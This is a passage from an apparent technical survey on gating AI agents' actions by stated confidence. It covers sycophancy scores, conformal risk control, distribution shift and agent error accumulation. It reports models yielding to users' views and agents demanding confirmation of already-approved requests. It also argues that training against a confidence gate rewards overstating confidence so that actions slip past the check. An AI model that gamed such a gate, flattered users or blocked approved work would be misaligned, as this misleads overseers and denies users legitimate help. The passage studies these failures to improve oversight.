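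These tests measured changes in the models' answers, but a gate on stated confidence also has to handle changes in confidence when the answer stays the same. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports two opposing effects in Gemma 3, GPT-4o and o1-preview. The models became more confident in an answer because they had already chosen it, which resembles the ownership bias found by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues. But they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, compared with advice that agreed.

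A model's stated confidence might drift even if the user never objects. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes sycophancy from changes caused by the model's own earlier replies, and isolates these changes with follow-up questions that neither agree nor disagree. Asking the model for its confidence again late in a long conversation is therefore a different measurement from asking at the start.

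A model can score better on calibration and still be swayed by the user. *PARROT* (2025), a benchmark of resistance to persuasion, describes 2024 work by Sicilia and colleagues, who found that following users' suggestions can sometimes improve calibration figures. A gate based on the model's stated confidence would then partly measure the user's reliability, and would fail when the user was confident but wrong.

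### Instructions, languages and releases

Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measured how far the support that a model expresses for a claim follows the user's own view. They wrote 32 prompts about each of 349 claims, ranging from sceptical to convinced, and screened out prompts that supplied new evidence. Two other language models then estimated the probability that each prompt and each reply conveyed. With $v$ for the user's apparent belief and $c$ for the model's, they fitted a line for each claim:

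$$\ln\frac{c}{1-c} = \alpha + \beta \ln\frac{v}{1-v}$$

The Pander Score is 100 times the average slope $\beta$. At 0, the user's view makes no difference to the model's expressed belief, and at 100, that belief moves as far as the user's on this scale.

The table gives the scores for six leading models in August 2026. The last column, calculated from the average slope, shows the support a model would express under instructions from a sceptic (20% belief) and a believer (80%) for a claim it would give 90% support with a neutral user.

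| | Score in conversation | Score under instructions | Expressed support, sceptic to believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | +1 | +19 | 87% to 92% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | +5 | +17 | 88% to 92% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +7 | +18 | 88% to 92% |
| Grok 4.6 | +14 | +34 | 85% to 94% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +16 | +65 | 79% to 96% |
| GLM-5.2 | +28 | +70 | 77% to 96% |

All 18 models in the study deferred more when the user assigned a task than when the user discussed the claim. This is a problem for agents, which mostly receive instructions. With a 90% threshold, this claim would pass or fail depending only on the user's attitude, even for the models that deferred least.

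The scores are based on impressions from ordinary prose, and a model asked for a percentage might behave differently. They also depend on which model is the judge. Used alone, GPT-5.4 Mini gave every model a score under instructions that was 6 to 34 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash did, though the models' ranking changed much less. An operator can avoid some of the problem by asking for confidence in a separate prompt that leaves out the user's opinion.

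The effect can also change with the model. Under instructions, Grok 4.1 Fast scored +84 and Grok 4.6 scored +34, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +12 and the later Fable 5 scored +19. The models in each pair differ in more than age, so these scores don't establish a trend. Even an improvement can invalidate a threshold. If a new release states 80% where the old one overconfidently stated 95%, a gate set at 90% will start to block answers it used to pass.

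Both Xia and colleagues and Botas and colleagues used only English, so their figures may not carry over to other languages. A model that changes its answer under pressure in another language may be yielding to the user, or it may never have known the answer in that language. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates the two cases by recording whether the model was right before the user applied any pressure. Leaving the user's opinion out of the prompt might prevent yielding, but it wouldn't help a model that doesn't know the answer.

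### Deliberately altered inputs

Someone may also alter an input on purpose. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, Obadinma and Zhu (2025) found that such changes could cut average stated confidence by up to 30%, even when the text kept its meaning. Many answers changed too, and in the worst case every originally correct answer did. Most of the defences they tried didn't help, and some made matters worse.

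Because these alterations were meant to lower confidence, they would directly cause a gate to block sound answers or send human reviewers too many cases. Raising a model's confidence in a harmful action would be more dangerous, and a test of lowered confidence can't show how easy that is. But a gate also fails if an altered input produces a wrong answer with confidence still above the threshold. A confidence estimate from the same model that reads the altered text gives little independent protection against this.

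### When the number decides

A model's stated confidence does not affect whether a task gets finished if it only informs a reader. But when a task can proceed only if the stated confidence is high enough, higher numbers let more tasks through, so any process that favours finished tasks also favours higher numbers.

Suppose an agent may act only if it states a confidence of at least $\tau$. Training gives it 1 point for a success and 0 otherwise. If its chance of success is $p$, it earns $p$ points on average when it states at least $\tau$ and nothing when it states less. Stating at least $\tau$ is therefore the better policy even when $p$ is 10%.

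A penalty for failed actions creates a break-even point, as in the abstention prompts. For a 90% gate, the penalty has to be 9 points. If it is only 3, training rewards the model for stating 90% or more whenever its real chance of success is above 75%. Even with the right penalty, training only pushes the stated number to the correct side of the threshold, so the number can still be inaccurate.

A milder version of the problem can arise without training. An operator might try ten prompts on an agent and keep the one that completes the most tasks. The wording tests show that some prompts produce higher confidence numbers for the same answers, and those prompts will get more actions past the gate. Unless the operator also counts harmful actions, the search will tend to select an overconfident prompt. Choosing between model releases by completion rate has the same effect.

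This is an argument, not an observed result, because none of the experiments described so far trained or selected a model with a gate between its confidence and its reward. Some of them do support individual steps of the argument. Guo, Gu and colleagues showed that a reward can change stated confidence substantially. Their reward made it more accurate, and a badly chosen one could presumably make it less accurate. Finlay and colleagues found that training only for correct answers left the stated number almost useless for ranking answers, even though the number did not affect the reward.

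Training for agreement had a much weaker effect in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026), where ECE rose by only 0.006, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Training can also reduce sycophancy. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026), it reduced the influence of an answer suggested in the question by 15 to 17 points across five models, but it reduced the tendency to give way to a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" by no more than 4 points. A developer who trains a model to resist one kind of pressure therefore still has to test it against the others.

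## What a hard constraint demands of a signal

A model's stated confidence can change when the prompt is reworded, a user objects or a new version is released. Frequent errors do little harm when the confidence only decides whether to show a spelling suggestion. But a check that approves payments is a hard constraint, because nobody reviews its decision before the money moves. A signal used to enforce a hard constraint should meet five requirements, all of which an operator can test.

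| Requirement | How to test it |
|---|---|
| A known limit on misses at the chosen threshold | Fix the threshold, run the gate on fresh cases that it should stop, and compute an upper limit on the share it lets through |
| Validity on the cases met in use | Draw the test cases from the gate's real traffic, and repeat the test when the traffic changes |
| Stability under rewording | Submit the same cases in different words and count the decisions that change |
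| A value on every case | Give the gate empty and garbled replies, and check that it blocks or escalates them |
| Independence from the system under constraint | Look for anything that could cause a harmful action and also make the signal look safe |

This is an unofficial engineering standard assembled from the research on gates and abstention. DNV's *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, from a company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, is consistent with it. The guide calls for rigorous, independent validation and lists industry-specific guidelines among the things still to be created. But it is a guide to methods, so it doesn't specify how low a miss rate must be.

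Prompted confidence most plainly fails the requirement of independence, because the model that proposes an action also supplies the confidence score. A misread instruction can produce both a wrong action and high confidence in it. A second check helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first check's. Two checks that each miss 10% of harmful actions would together miss 1% if their errors were unrelated, but 10% if they missed the same ones. DNV notes that outside validators work best when they have seen training data similar to the model's, but similar data may make them less independent by leading them to the same errors.

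A limit on misses doesn't require a signal that is independent of the model. If enough test cases show that a gate misses fewer than one harmful action in 1,000, the limit holds whatever signal the gate uses, but only for the kinds of cases tested. If a new kind of input causes errors and also raises the model's confidence, a signal from the same model won't show that the limit no longer applies.

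### The arithmetic of rare cases

Suppose a system receives 10,000 requests a day and a gate should stop 200 of them. If the gate relies on a signal that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it stops 180 and lets 20 through. It also stops 980 of the 9,800 good requests. Reviewers would see more than five good requests for every bad one, and might start approving flagged requests out of habit.

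This is already a strong signal. If the scores of good and bad requests follow two normal curves of the same width, catching 90% with 10% false alarms corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.965. Most of the values that researchers have measured for stated confidence lie between 0.6 and 0.85, although for wrong answers and not for harmful requests. On the same assumption, a gate that catches a share $c$ of the bad requests stops a share $F$ of the good ones, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution:

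$$F = \Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(c) - \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})\bigr)$$

| Share of bad requests caught | Bad requests let through per day | Good requests stopped, AUROC 0.965 | Good requests stopped, AUROC 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | 980 | about 5,300 |
| 99% | 2 | about 4,000 | about 8,500 |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | about 6,900 | about 9,500 |

With the better signal, catching 99% of bad requests instead of 90% blocks roughly 170 more good requests for each extra bad one caught. Going from 99% to 99.9% blocks about 1,600 more for each. Real scores won't follow normal curves exactly, especially when a model rounds its percentages to a few common values, but the pattern is general. The last few bad requests tend to look like good ones, so a gate can't stop them without stopping good ones too.

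Low miss rates are also expensive to demonstrate. If a gate misses a share $p$ of the cases it should stop, the chance that it misses none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To rule out a miss rate of 0.1% or more with 95% confidence, an operator needs

$$0.999^{\,n} \le 0.05 \;\;\Longleftrightarrow\;\; n \ge 2{,}995$$

The test requires about 3,000 should-stop cases with no misses, or about 4,700 if there is one miss. In the example, only 2% of requests are bad, so collecting 3,000 bad ones would take about 150,000 labelled requests, or 15 days of traffic. An operator could write bad requests for the test, but they may not resemble real ones. Rewording 30 incidents into 3,000 requests would not produce 3,000 independent cases.

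### How conformal risk control sets a threshold

Instead of testing a threshold, an operator can start from a tolerable error rate and derive the threshold from labelled data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gave a general recipe for this:

1. Freeze the model, the prompt and the signal, and collect $n$ labelled examples that resemble future cases.
2. For every candidate threshold, give each example a loss between 0 and 1. In the simplest version the loss is 1 if the gate passes something harmful and 0 otherwise.
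3. Average the losses at each threshold $\lambda$ to get the observed risk $\hat R_n(\lambda)$.
4. Pick the least strict threshold that satisfies the condition below, where $\alpha$ is the tolerable risk. If none does, use the strictest setting, which for a gate means blocking everything.

$$\frac{n\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + 1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The added 1 stands for the next case, whose loss is not yet known. If the operator knew it, she could choose a threshold at which the average loss over all $n+1$ cases is at most $\alpha$. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new case is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so its expected loss is also at most $\alpha$. Because its loss is unknown, the method uses the worst possible value, which can only make the threshold stricter.

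With 999 examples and a target of 1%, the condition allows up to nine misses, since (9 + 1) / 1,000 = 0.01. At a target of 0.0001 (one in 10,000), even no misses gives 1 / (n + 1), so the method needs at least 9,999 examples. With fewer, the rule withholds everything. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026) explains this for its own version of the rule.

The method's guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of examples that the operator might have collected. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried it on images of gut polyps, with a target of missing at most 10% of polyp pixels. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 images for setting the threshold, the miss rate averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were roughly normally distributed, about 45% of the splits exceeded 10%. Some of this spread comes from testing on only 781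 images, but a hospital would have just one split and couldn't tell whether it met the target.

A related method called Learn-then-Test gives a stronger guarantee, that the chosen threshold meets the target with, say, 95% probability. It tries thresholds from strict to lenient and stops at the first one that fails a statistical test. For a miss rate of 0.1%, it needs 2,995 should-stop cases without a miss for 95% confidence, compared with 999 for the average guarantee.

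### Which error rate the guarantee covers

The 20 bad requests that get through each day are 10% of the 200 bad requests, 0.23% of the 8,840 requests that pass, and 0.2% of all 10,000. If the examples in step 1 are ordinary traffic, conformal risk control limits the last of these error rates. A target of 2% would then require no gate, because only 2% of all requests are bad.

To limit the share of bad requests that get through, the operator has to calibrate on bad requests alone. A target of one in 10,000 then requires 9,999 bad requests. At the 2% rate, collecting that many takes about half a million requests in total.

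Someone who sees only the released answers cares about the error rate among them. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) argues that knowing how often the model is right when it answers is more useful than knowing the joint probability that it answers and is wrong.

The error rate among submitted answers can be much higher than the share of all problems that receive a wrong answer. Chen and Li had the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, after some further training, write one answer per mathematics problem within a fixed token budget. They scored each answer's uncertainty from the probabilities of the least probable tenth of its tokens. After they set the threshold for submitting answers on labelled problems from a harder collection, wrong submissions there fell from 30.3% to 5.8% of all problems, within the guaranteed limit of 6.5%. Correct submissions exceeded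 wrong ones by 10.8 points, so they made up 16.6% of all problems, and about 26% of the submitted answers were wrong.

The standard method doesn't directly apply to the error rate among released answers, because it requires a loss that never grows as the release threshold gets stricter. This error rate can grow, for example when a stricter threshold removes only right answers. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a loss can grow this way, the true risk can exceed the target by almost any amount.

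Two later papers relax the requirement. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) attributes the guarantee to stability, meaning that no single example has much effect on the chosen threshold, and extends it to other losses where this holds. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) allows an added error term in the guarantee and compensates by aiming for a lower target. This works only if the error term is smaller than the original target, which is a serious restriction when that target is one in 10,000.

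### Targets that no threshold can meet

In June 2026 an independent researcher asked when methods of this kind can succeed at all. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, starts from the model's base error $\mu$, its average loss when it answers everything. Let $\alpha$ be the highest tolerable average loss among released answers and $M$ the largest loss that one answer can cause. If the gate releases a share $p$ of the answers, these contribute at most $\alpha p$ to the total loss, and the withheld ones at most $M(1-p)$:

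$$\mu \le \alpha p + M(1-p) \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; 1 - p \ge \frac{\mu - \alpha}{M - \alpha}$$

If a model gets 20% of its answers wrong, the target error rate is 5% and $M = 1$, the gate must withhold at least 0.15 / 0.95, or 15.8%, of the answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 200 are wrong. With a perfect signal, the gate could withhold 158 of those, leaving 42 errors among 842 answers.

This minimum assumes a signal good enough that the gate never withholds a right answer. With an ordinary signal, the gate must withhold far more. In the simulation by Yona and colleagues, the model got 25% of its answers wrong and the target was 5%, so the formula gives a minimum of 21% of answers withheld. With a signal whose AUROC was 0.71, the gate withheld 52% of the right answers and about 62% of all answers.

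Kotte tested the theory on six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, eight datasets and six signals, including token probabilities and agreement between repeated samples. At error targets from 5% to 20%, statistical tests could certify a threshold in only 51 to 80 of the 716 combinations, depending on the test. Most of the certified combinations came from a single easy task, extracting data into a fixed format. On questions people typed into Google, even the largest model got 70% wrong, so meeting a 10% target would have required withholding at least two thirds of its answers.

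Certified thresholds were reliable, though. On the main split of the data, none exceeded its target in testing. Over five splits, only one of the 409 certificates from the most permissive of the three main tests failed.

### When the new cases stop resembling the old

All of these guarantees depend on new cases resembling the labelled ones. Kotte deliberately broke this condition by setting thresholds on one dataset and using them on another, such as from news articles to social media, or from trivia to the Google questions. The thresholds missed the 10% target on 14 of 16 transfers, and the two that met it released almost no answers. After moving from trivia to the Google questions, one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 52% of its released answers wrong.

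The test was harsh, since base error on the new data ranged from 40% to 84%. Smaller changes did less damage, at least when the threshold could adapt. Adaptive conformal inference moves the threshold after each case according to whether the released answer was wrong. On data split by order to imitate gradual change over time, a fixed threshold missed the target in 15 of 25 set-ups and the adaptive one in only one. On the transfers between datasets, however, the adaptive method also failed 14 times out of 16, at all seven adjustment speeds Kotte tried.

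Kotte's remedy is a monitor that has to earn each release. For every candidate threshold, it keeps a running upper limit on the error rate of the cases that would have passed:

$$U = A + \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\Bigl(\frac n4 + \rho\Bigr)\Bigl(2\ln\frac1\delta + \ln\frac{n/4+\rho}{\rho}\Bigr)}$$

$A$ is the error rate observed in the $n$ cases above that threshold, $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the limit ever fails, and $\rho$ is a setting. The monitor releases an answer only if its score reaches a threshold whose limit is below the target. Because the limit holds at every moment at once, the operator can check it after each case without weakening it.

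On the 16 transfers, the monitor stayed within the target only by withholding every answer. It did release answers where the target was reachable. With Kotte's settings ($\delta = 0.1$, $\rho = 25$), a 10% target and a single threshold, the formula permits the first release after 212 cases without an error. This matches one of the demonstrations, in which the monitor withheld 212 of 600 extraction tasks and released the other 388 with no mistakes. At a target of 0.1%, the same formula requires about 3.8 million error-free cases. Kotte acknowledges that the limit is too cautious when errors are rare and that a tighter one could replace it.

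The monitor also needs a verdict on every case, including the withheld ones. Kotte proves that a method that learns only from the cases it releases can't give this kind of guarantee under arbitrary change, unless it releases nothing. Such a method can't detect that a new kind of case is dangerous without releasing one, and the first one released may already be wrong. If the monitor gates actions such as payments, someone would have to judge what each blocked payment would have done. If software could make that judgement immediately, the operator could use that software as the gate. So the monitor seems most useful where verdicts arrive soon after a decision, but too late to guide it.

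*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) applies a related method to a medical model that kept training while it answered a stream of exam questions. The running error rate never exceeded the target in 20 runs at each of three targets, 20%, 25% and 30%. At 20% and 25%, the model was wrong too often on average, and the method stayed under the target by withholding answers.

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested small models that choose from a fixed list of options. The tests used new subjects, different mixes of correct answers, and lists with the right option removed. The researchers' signal combines several measures of uncertainty, and they trained it partly on data from two other kinds of change. With a certified threshold and a target of 10%, it exceeded the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests, compared with 5 to 15 for the model's highest option probability, certified the same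 way. A better signal evidently helps when conditions change, but Saeed and colleagues say no guarantee is possible for changes the operator hasn't seen.

A gate that blocks everything meets any error target, so an operator might also require it to release a minimum share of cases. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, certify both requirements together when the mix of inputs changes but the right treatment of each input doesn't. Certifying the error limit requires labelled examples from the old setting, while certifying the minimum share requires unlabelled examples from the new one.

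In 1,024 simulated settings, the method issued 583 certificates when it was given the exact change in the mix, and none failed. An operator could use only the version that estimates the change, which issued eight. On a real transfer from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, it issued none. That is much safer than issuing a false certificate, but it leaves the operator without a gate.

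### What the labels and the signal measure

A guarantee also inherits the errors in its labels. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) shows this for models that turn questions into database queries. The usual automatic label counts a query as correct if it returns the same result as a reference query on one database. A wrong query can pass by coincidence, for example if it omits a condition that doesn't affect the result on that database.

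One study sampled 50 queries for each of 508 questions and used the share of queries that returned the most common result as the confidence signal. It then set the confidence threshold so that at most 10% of questions would get a wrong answer. When two experts judged the answers from two of the models without seeing the automatic labels, they found that 20.0% and 17.2% of questions had wrong answers.

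A stricter automatic test, which compares the queries on several databases, still mislabeled many answers. The experts found fault with only about 37% of the answers it rejected, and with 15% to 18% of those it accepted. Labels for an agent's actions may well be less reliable, because people can disagree about whether an action was harmful.

Even with perfect labels and plenty of data, a signal can measure the wrong kind of uncertainty. In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) distinguishes uncertainty due to missing data, such as a new customer with no history, from uncertainty about changed circumstances. According to the theorem, raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy among the released cases if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than the cases above it.

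Doku tested this on film recommendations, online shopping and hospital triage, not on language models. Where data were missing, withholding cases with few past observations improved accuracy almost steadily. But when the system learned from older film ratings and had to predict newer ones, accuracy dropped at three points as the threshold rose, no fewer than when cases were withheld at random. A long history counted as strong evidence even though tastes had changed. Signals based on recent activity, or on disagreement among several models, reduced the three drops to one or two.

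A language model's stated confidence could fail in the same way on a fact that has changed since training, such as the superseded asylum allowance. For actions, the mismatch can be more basic. A model may be rightly certain that it has found the folder the user named, yet have no authorisation to delete it. Because confidence in being correct doesn't measure permission, no confidence threshold can establish that the deletion is authorised.

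### Putting a prompted score inside the method

Kotte points out that conformal risk control can work with any score, provided that new cases resemble the old ones. An operator could ask a model for a percentage, collect labelled examples and let the method choose the threshold. The number needn't be calibrated, since the method uses it only to order the cases. If the order carries no information, the method becomes stricter until the average loss is low enough, and at a demanding target it may block everything. Replies without a readable number also need a rule. For their own signal, Chen and Li use the safe rule of treating invalid output as infinitely uncertain and withholding it.

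Rounded percentages make the threshold coarse. Suppose a model rates its confidence that each of 999 proposed actions is safe, and a 1% target allows nine harmful ones through. It states 99% for 150 actions, of which four are harmful, and 95% for another 700, of which 25 are harmful. A threshold of 95% would pass 29 harmful actions, so the operator has to use 99% and block 849 actions. A signal that could rank the 700 actions by risk might let hundreds of them proceed.

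Combining a stated percentage with other signals might provide that finer ranking, though the evidence isn't encouraging. Kotte merged several signals into one and gained only 0.004 in AUROC on average. The merged signal was never certified where all the single signals had failed. None of the six signals in that study was a stated percentage, so the combination remains untested.

The guarantee also applies to the whole stream of cases, not to each group within it. If 5% of requests arrive in a second language, and the gate misses 10% of the harmful ones there but only 0.5% elsewhere, the overall miss rate is 0.98%, assuming harmful requests are equally common in both groups. The gate then meets a 1% target despite its high miss rate in the second language. An operator can calibrate each group separately, but each group then needs its own full set of labelled examples.

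A new prompt or model release voids the guarantee until the operator repeats the calibration. Attackers also undermine it when they try many wordings until one gets a high confidence, because those cases don't resemble the labelled ones. Calibration also can't make the signal independent of the model. If further training leads the model to state higher numbers for the same actions, more harmful actions pass the unchanged threshold until someone collects new labels.

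## Gating an agent's actions by prompt and by code

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as functions that search a database, run a program or send a payment. A chatbot's mistake does no harm until a reader acts on it, but an agent's can immediately delete a record or pay the wrong person, and the agent's later steps then build on the result.

### How errors add up over a run

Suppose each step of a task has a 1% chance of an error that nobody flags, and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one such error in 50 steps is

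$$1 - 0.99^{50} = 0.395$$

or 39.5%. To keep it below 1%, the error rate per step would have to be about one in 5,000.

The chance that a run contains an error depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If a misread instruction causes an error at every step of a run, the errors all fall in a few runs and the chance stays at 1%. If no run contains more than one error, the chance rises to 50%.

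Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, use two coin-toss steps to show why confidence in single steps can't settle the matter. Each step succeeds half the time, so a stated confidence of 50% is perfectly calibrated for both, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But if both steps succeed on heads of the same toss, the run succeeds half the time, and if one needs heads and the other tails, it never does. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the chance that both succeed is

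$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

where $\sigma_i = \sqrt{p_i - p_i^2}$ is the standard deviation of step $i$'s outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0. With two steps at 90% and a correlation of 0.5, the chance is 85.5% instead of 81%.

Lin and colleagues measured how errors accumulate in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent has up to 50 steps to finish a task. A built-in planner calculates how many steps remain, and a step counts as wrong if it increases that number. For the small model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no wrong step, but 62% had none. Multiplication therefore overstated the risk, though 38% of runs still had at least one wrong step.

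After a first wrong step, the agent got back to its earlier distance from the goal about 60% of the time but finished the task in only 10% of such runs. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 63% and 8%. Lin and colleagues attribute the low completion rate to the steps spent undoing the damage, though the runs with errors were probably harder tasks to begin with.

### Confidence reported during a run

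The two ALFWorld agents still stated average confidences of 86% and 84% in their action at the first wrong step, much like the small models that Theron tested on mathematics.

At every step, the agents also stated the chance that the whole task would succeed. Lin and colleagues compared this estimate with one from a formula that used only the step number, which they had fitted to the outcomes of other runs. Their tests included HotpotQA, a set of questions that the agent answered by looking up articles, usually in about three steps.

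| | Stated chance: calibration error | Stated chance: AUROC | Step number: calibration error | Step number: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.591 | 0.046 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.533 | 0.021 | 0.755 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.293 | 0.009 | 0.768 |

On the long household tasks, counting steps predicted success far better than asking the agent for its chance of success. This is partly because successful runs finish early, so an agent still working at step 45 will probably fail. On HotpotQA, the difference between the two methods in ranking runs was small and could be due to chance. When Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same questions, its stated chances ranked runs better than the step number did, but their calibration error was 0.248, about twice that of the weaker Qwen model.

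In all four tests, the agents were more overconfident late in a run. On ALFWorld, Qwen's stated chance of success was 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. Llama's was 30 points too high at first and 83 at the end. Their stated confidence in the current action was too low throughout, so an operator can't use one of these numbers to correct the other.

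Llama's AUROC of 0.293 means that it tended to be more confident in runs that failed. Some of this probably comes from pooling all the steps. Llama's stated chance of success rose from roughly 60% early in the run to more than 83% late in it, while the share of surviving runs that would succeed fell. Its AUROC among runs at the same step could be higher. But a gate with one fixed threshold for the whole run also pools the steps, so it would become more permissive as the remaining runs became less likely to succeed.

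Larger models also have trouble judging coding work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where a typical solution changes about four files. A separate copy of the model doing the work estimated the chance of success before the work began, during it, and after seeing the finished patch. The copy could read the code but not run the tests. In one version of the final review, the copy was prompted to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

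| | Patches that worked | Stated chance, ordinary review | AUROC before work | AUROC, ordinary review | AUROC, bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the patch seemed to make the model's estimates less informative, perhaps because a plausible patch is reassuring. But with 100 tasks, none of the differences in AUROC is statistically significant.

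If a system had automatically accepted every patch that the reviewer gave at least a 70% chance of being correct, it would have accepted 72% of the faulty patches under ordinary review, averaged over the three models. The bug-finding prompt reduced this to 45%. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave an 85% chance to a one-line change that added a field to a search. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% because it had found that later code would drop the field from the result.

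That is a large gain from a change of wording, but it roughly doubled the cost per patch, from $0.23 to $0.52. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered confidence about equally on good and bad patches, and rescaling the ordinary confidence numbers with labelled data gave much better calibration. For Claude and Gemini, confidence fell more on the bad patches, as a gate requires, but this difference could also be due to chance.

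Estimates made during the work were no better for deciding when to stop an agent. Claude's average confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. It fell by 46 points in runs that succeeded and by 38 in runs that failed, so stopping an agent whenever its confidence dropped would also end runs that would have succeeded.

The best result for prompting comes from older models playing Minecraft. *Uncertainty in Action* (Yu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compares five ways of asking agents how confident they are in what they perceive and what they plan to do, using 30 tasks that range from finding a pig to obtaining a diamond.

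| How the prompt asked GPT-4V | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| In a separate session, about its own answer | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| After step-by-step reasoning | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| After writing a plan | 0.15 | 0.82 |
| For several options with a probability each | 0.17 | 0.73 |

Every alternative beat the direct question, including with two models fine-tuned for Minecraft, though the best AUROCs for those two were 0.64 and 0.72. But Yu and colleagues averaged the confidence over all the steps and five attempts at each task. A model could score well just by reporting lower confidence for harder tasks, such as getting a diamond rather than a pig, and a gate couldn't use that to determine whether the next action is safe.

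An operator can also ignore the agent's statements and compare repeated runs. Stoisser, Martell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know*, built an agent that summarises medical databases and abstains when its runs disagree. One of its signals is the choice of tables. If table $t$ appears in a share $\hat p_t$ of the runs, and $C$ is the set of all tables used, the uncertainty is

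$$u = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{t \in C} -\bigl[\hat p_t \log_2 \hat p_t + (1-\hat p_t)\log_2(1-\hat p_t)\bigr]$$

If all five runs use one table and two of them also use another, the terms are 0 and 0.97, and the average is about 0.49. Software adds this average to a measure of disagreement among the summaries and withholds the answer if the total is too high. People set the threshold by inspecting examples, so the error rate has no guaranteed limit. The method suits agents that only read data, because five trial runs of a payment agent would send five payments unless the operator ran them on a realistic copy of the payment system.

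### The same policy in a prompt and in code

Software can also check whether the conditions for an action hold, without estimating how likely the agent is to be right. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, compared this approach with putting the policy in a prompt. They distinguish three reasons for an agent to pause:

- it lacks information that the tool requires, such as which of two employees called Sarah should get a bonus;
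- it can't confirm the state of a system, such as whether a server has restarted;
- the user hasn't approved the specific action.

The test has 144 simulated requests to agents that manage staff records or servers. The agent should pause on 120 of them, and in the other 24 the user has supplied and approved everything. The safety rate is the share of the 120 hazardous requests on which the agent stopped or gave a warning. The usability rate is the share of the 24 safe requests that it carried out without unnecessary questions.

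Seven models handled the requests under three conditions. In the first, the prompt contained no policy and told the agent to work efficiently and not delay. In the second, the prompt included the policy, telling the agent to try not to guess unclear details and to make sure that the user wanted any sensitive operation. In the third, code around each tool also enforced the policy.

| | Safety: no policy | Safety: prompt | Safety: code | Usability: no policy | Usability: prompt | Usability: code |
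|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 79.2% | 4.2% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.3% | 77.5% | 90.0% | 70.8% | 79.2% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 63.3% | 87.5% | 91.7% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.2% | 75.8% | 90.8% | 25.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% | 75.8% | 90.0% | 29.2% | 8.3% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% | 81.7% | 90.8% | 45.8% | 62.5% | 91.7% |
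| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.2% | 77.5% | 88.3% | 54.2% | 66.7% | 83.3% |

The prompt made GPT-4o much safer, but the agent carried out only one of the 24 approved requests because it kept asking users to confirm what they had already confirmed. An operator who measured only safety would have called the prompt a success. The two Claude models asked for confirmation too often even without a policy, and the prompt made this worse.

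GPT-5.4-mini and both Gemini models improved on both measures with the prompt alone, so a prompted policy can work, at least for some models. The gains were modest. Two to four more safe requests went through, and Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped just two more hazardous ones. Newer models weren't consistently better, as Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly the same trouble as the much older GPT-4o.

Every model had its highest safety rate when code enforced the policy, but Llama's usability was lowest in that condition. It completed 22 of the safe requests with no policy, 20 with the policy in the prompt and 18 with the policy in code.

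### How much of the gain came from code

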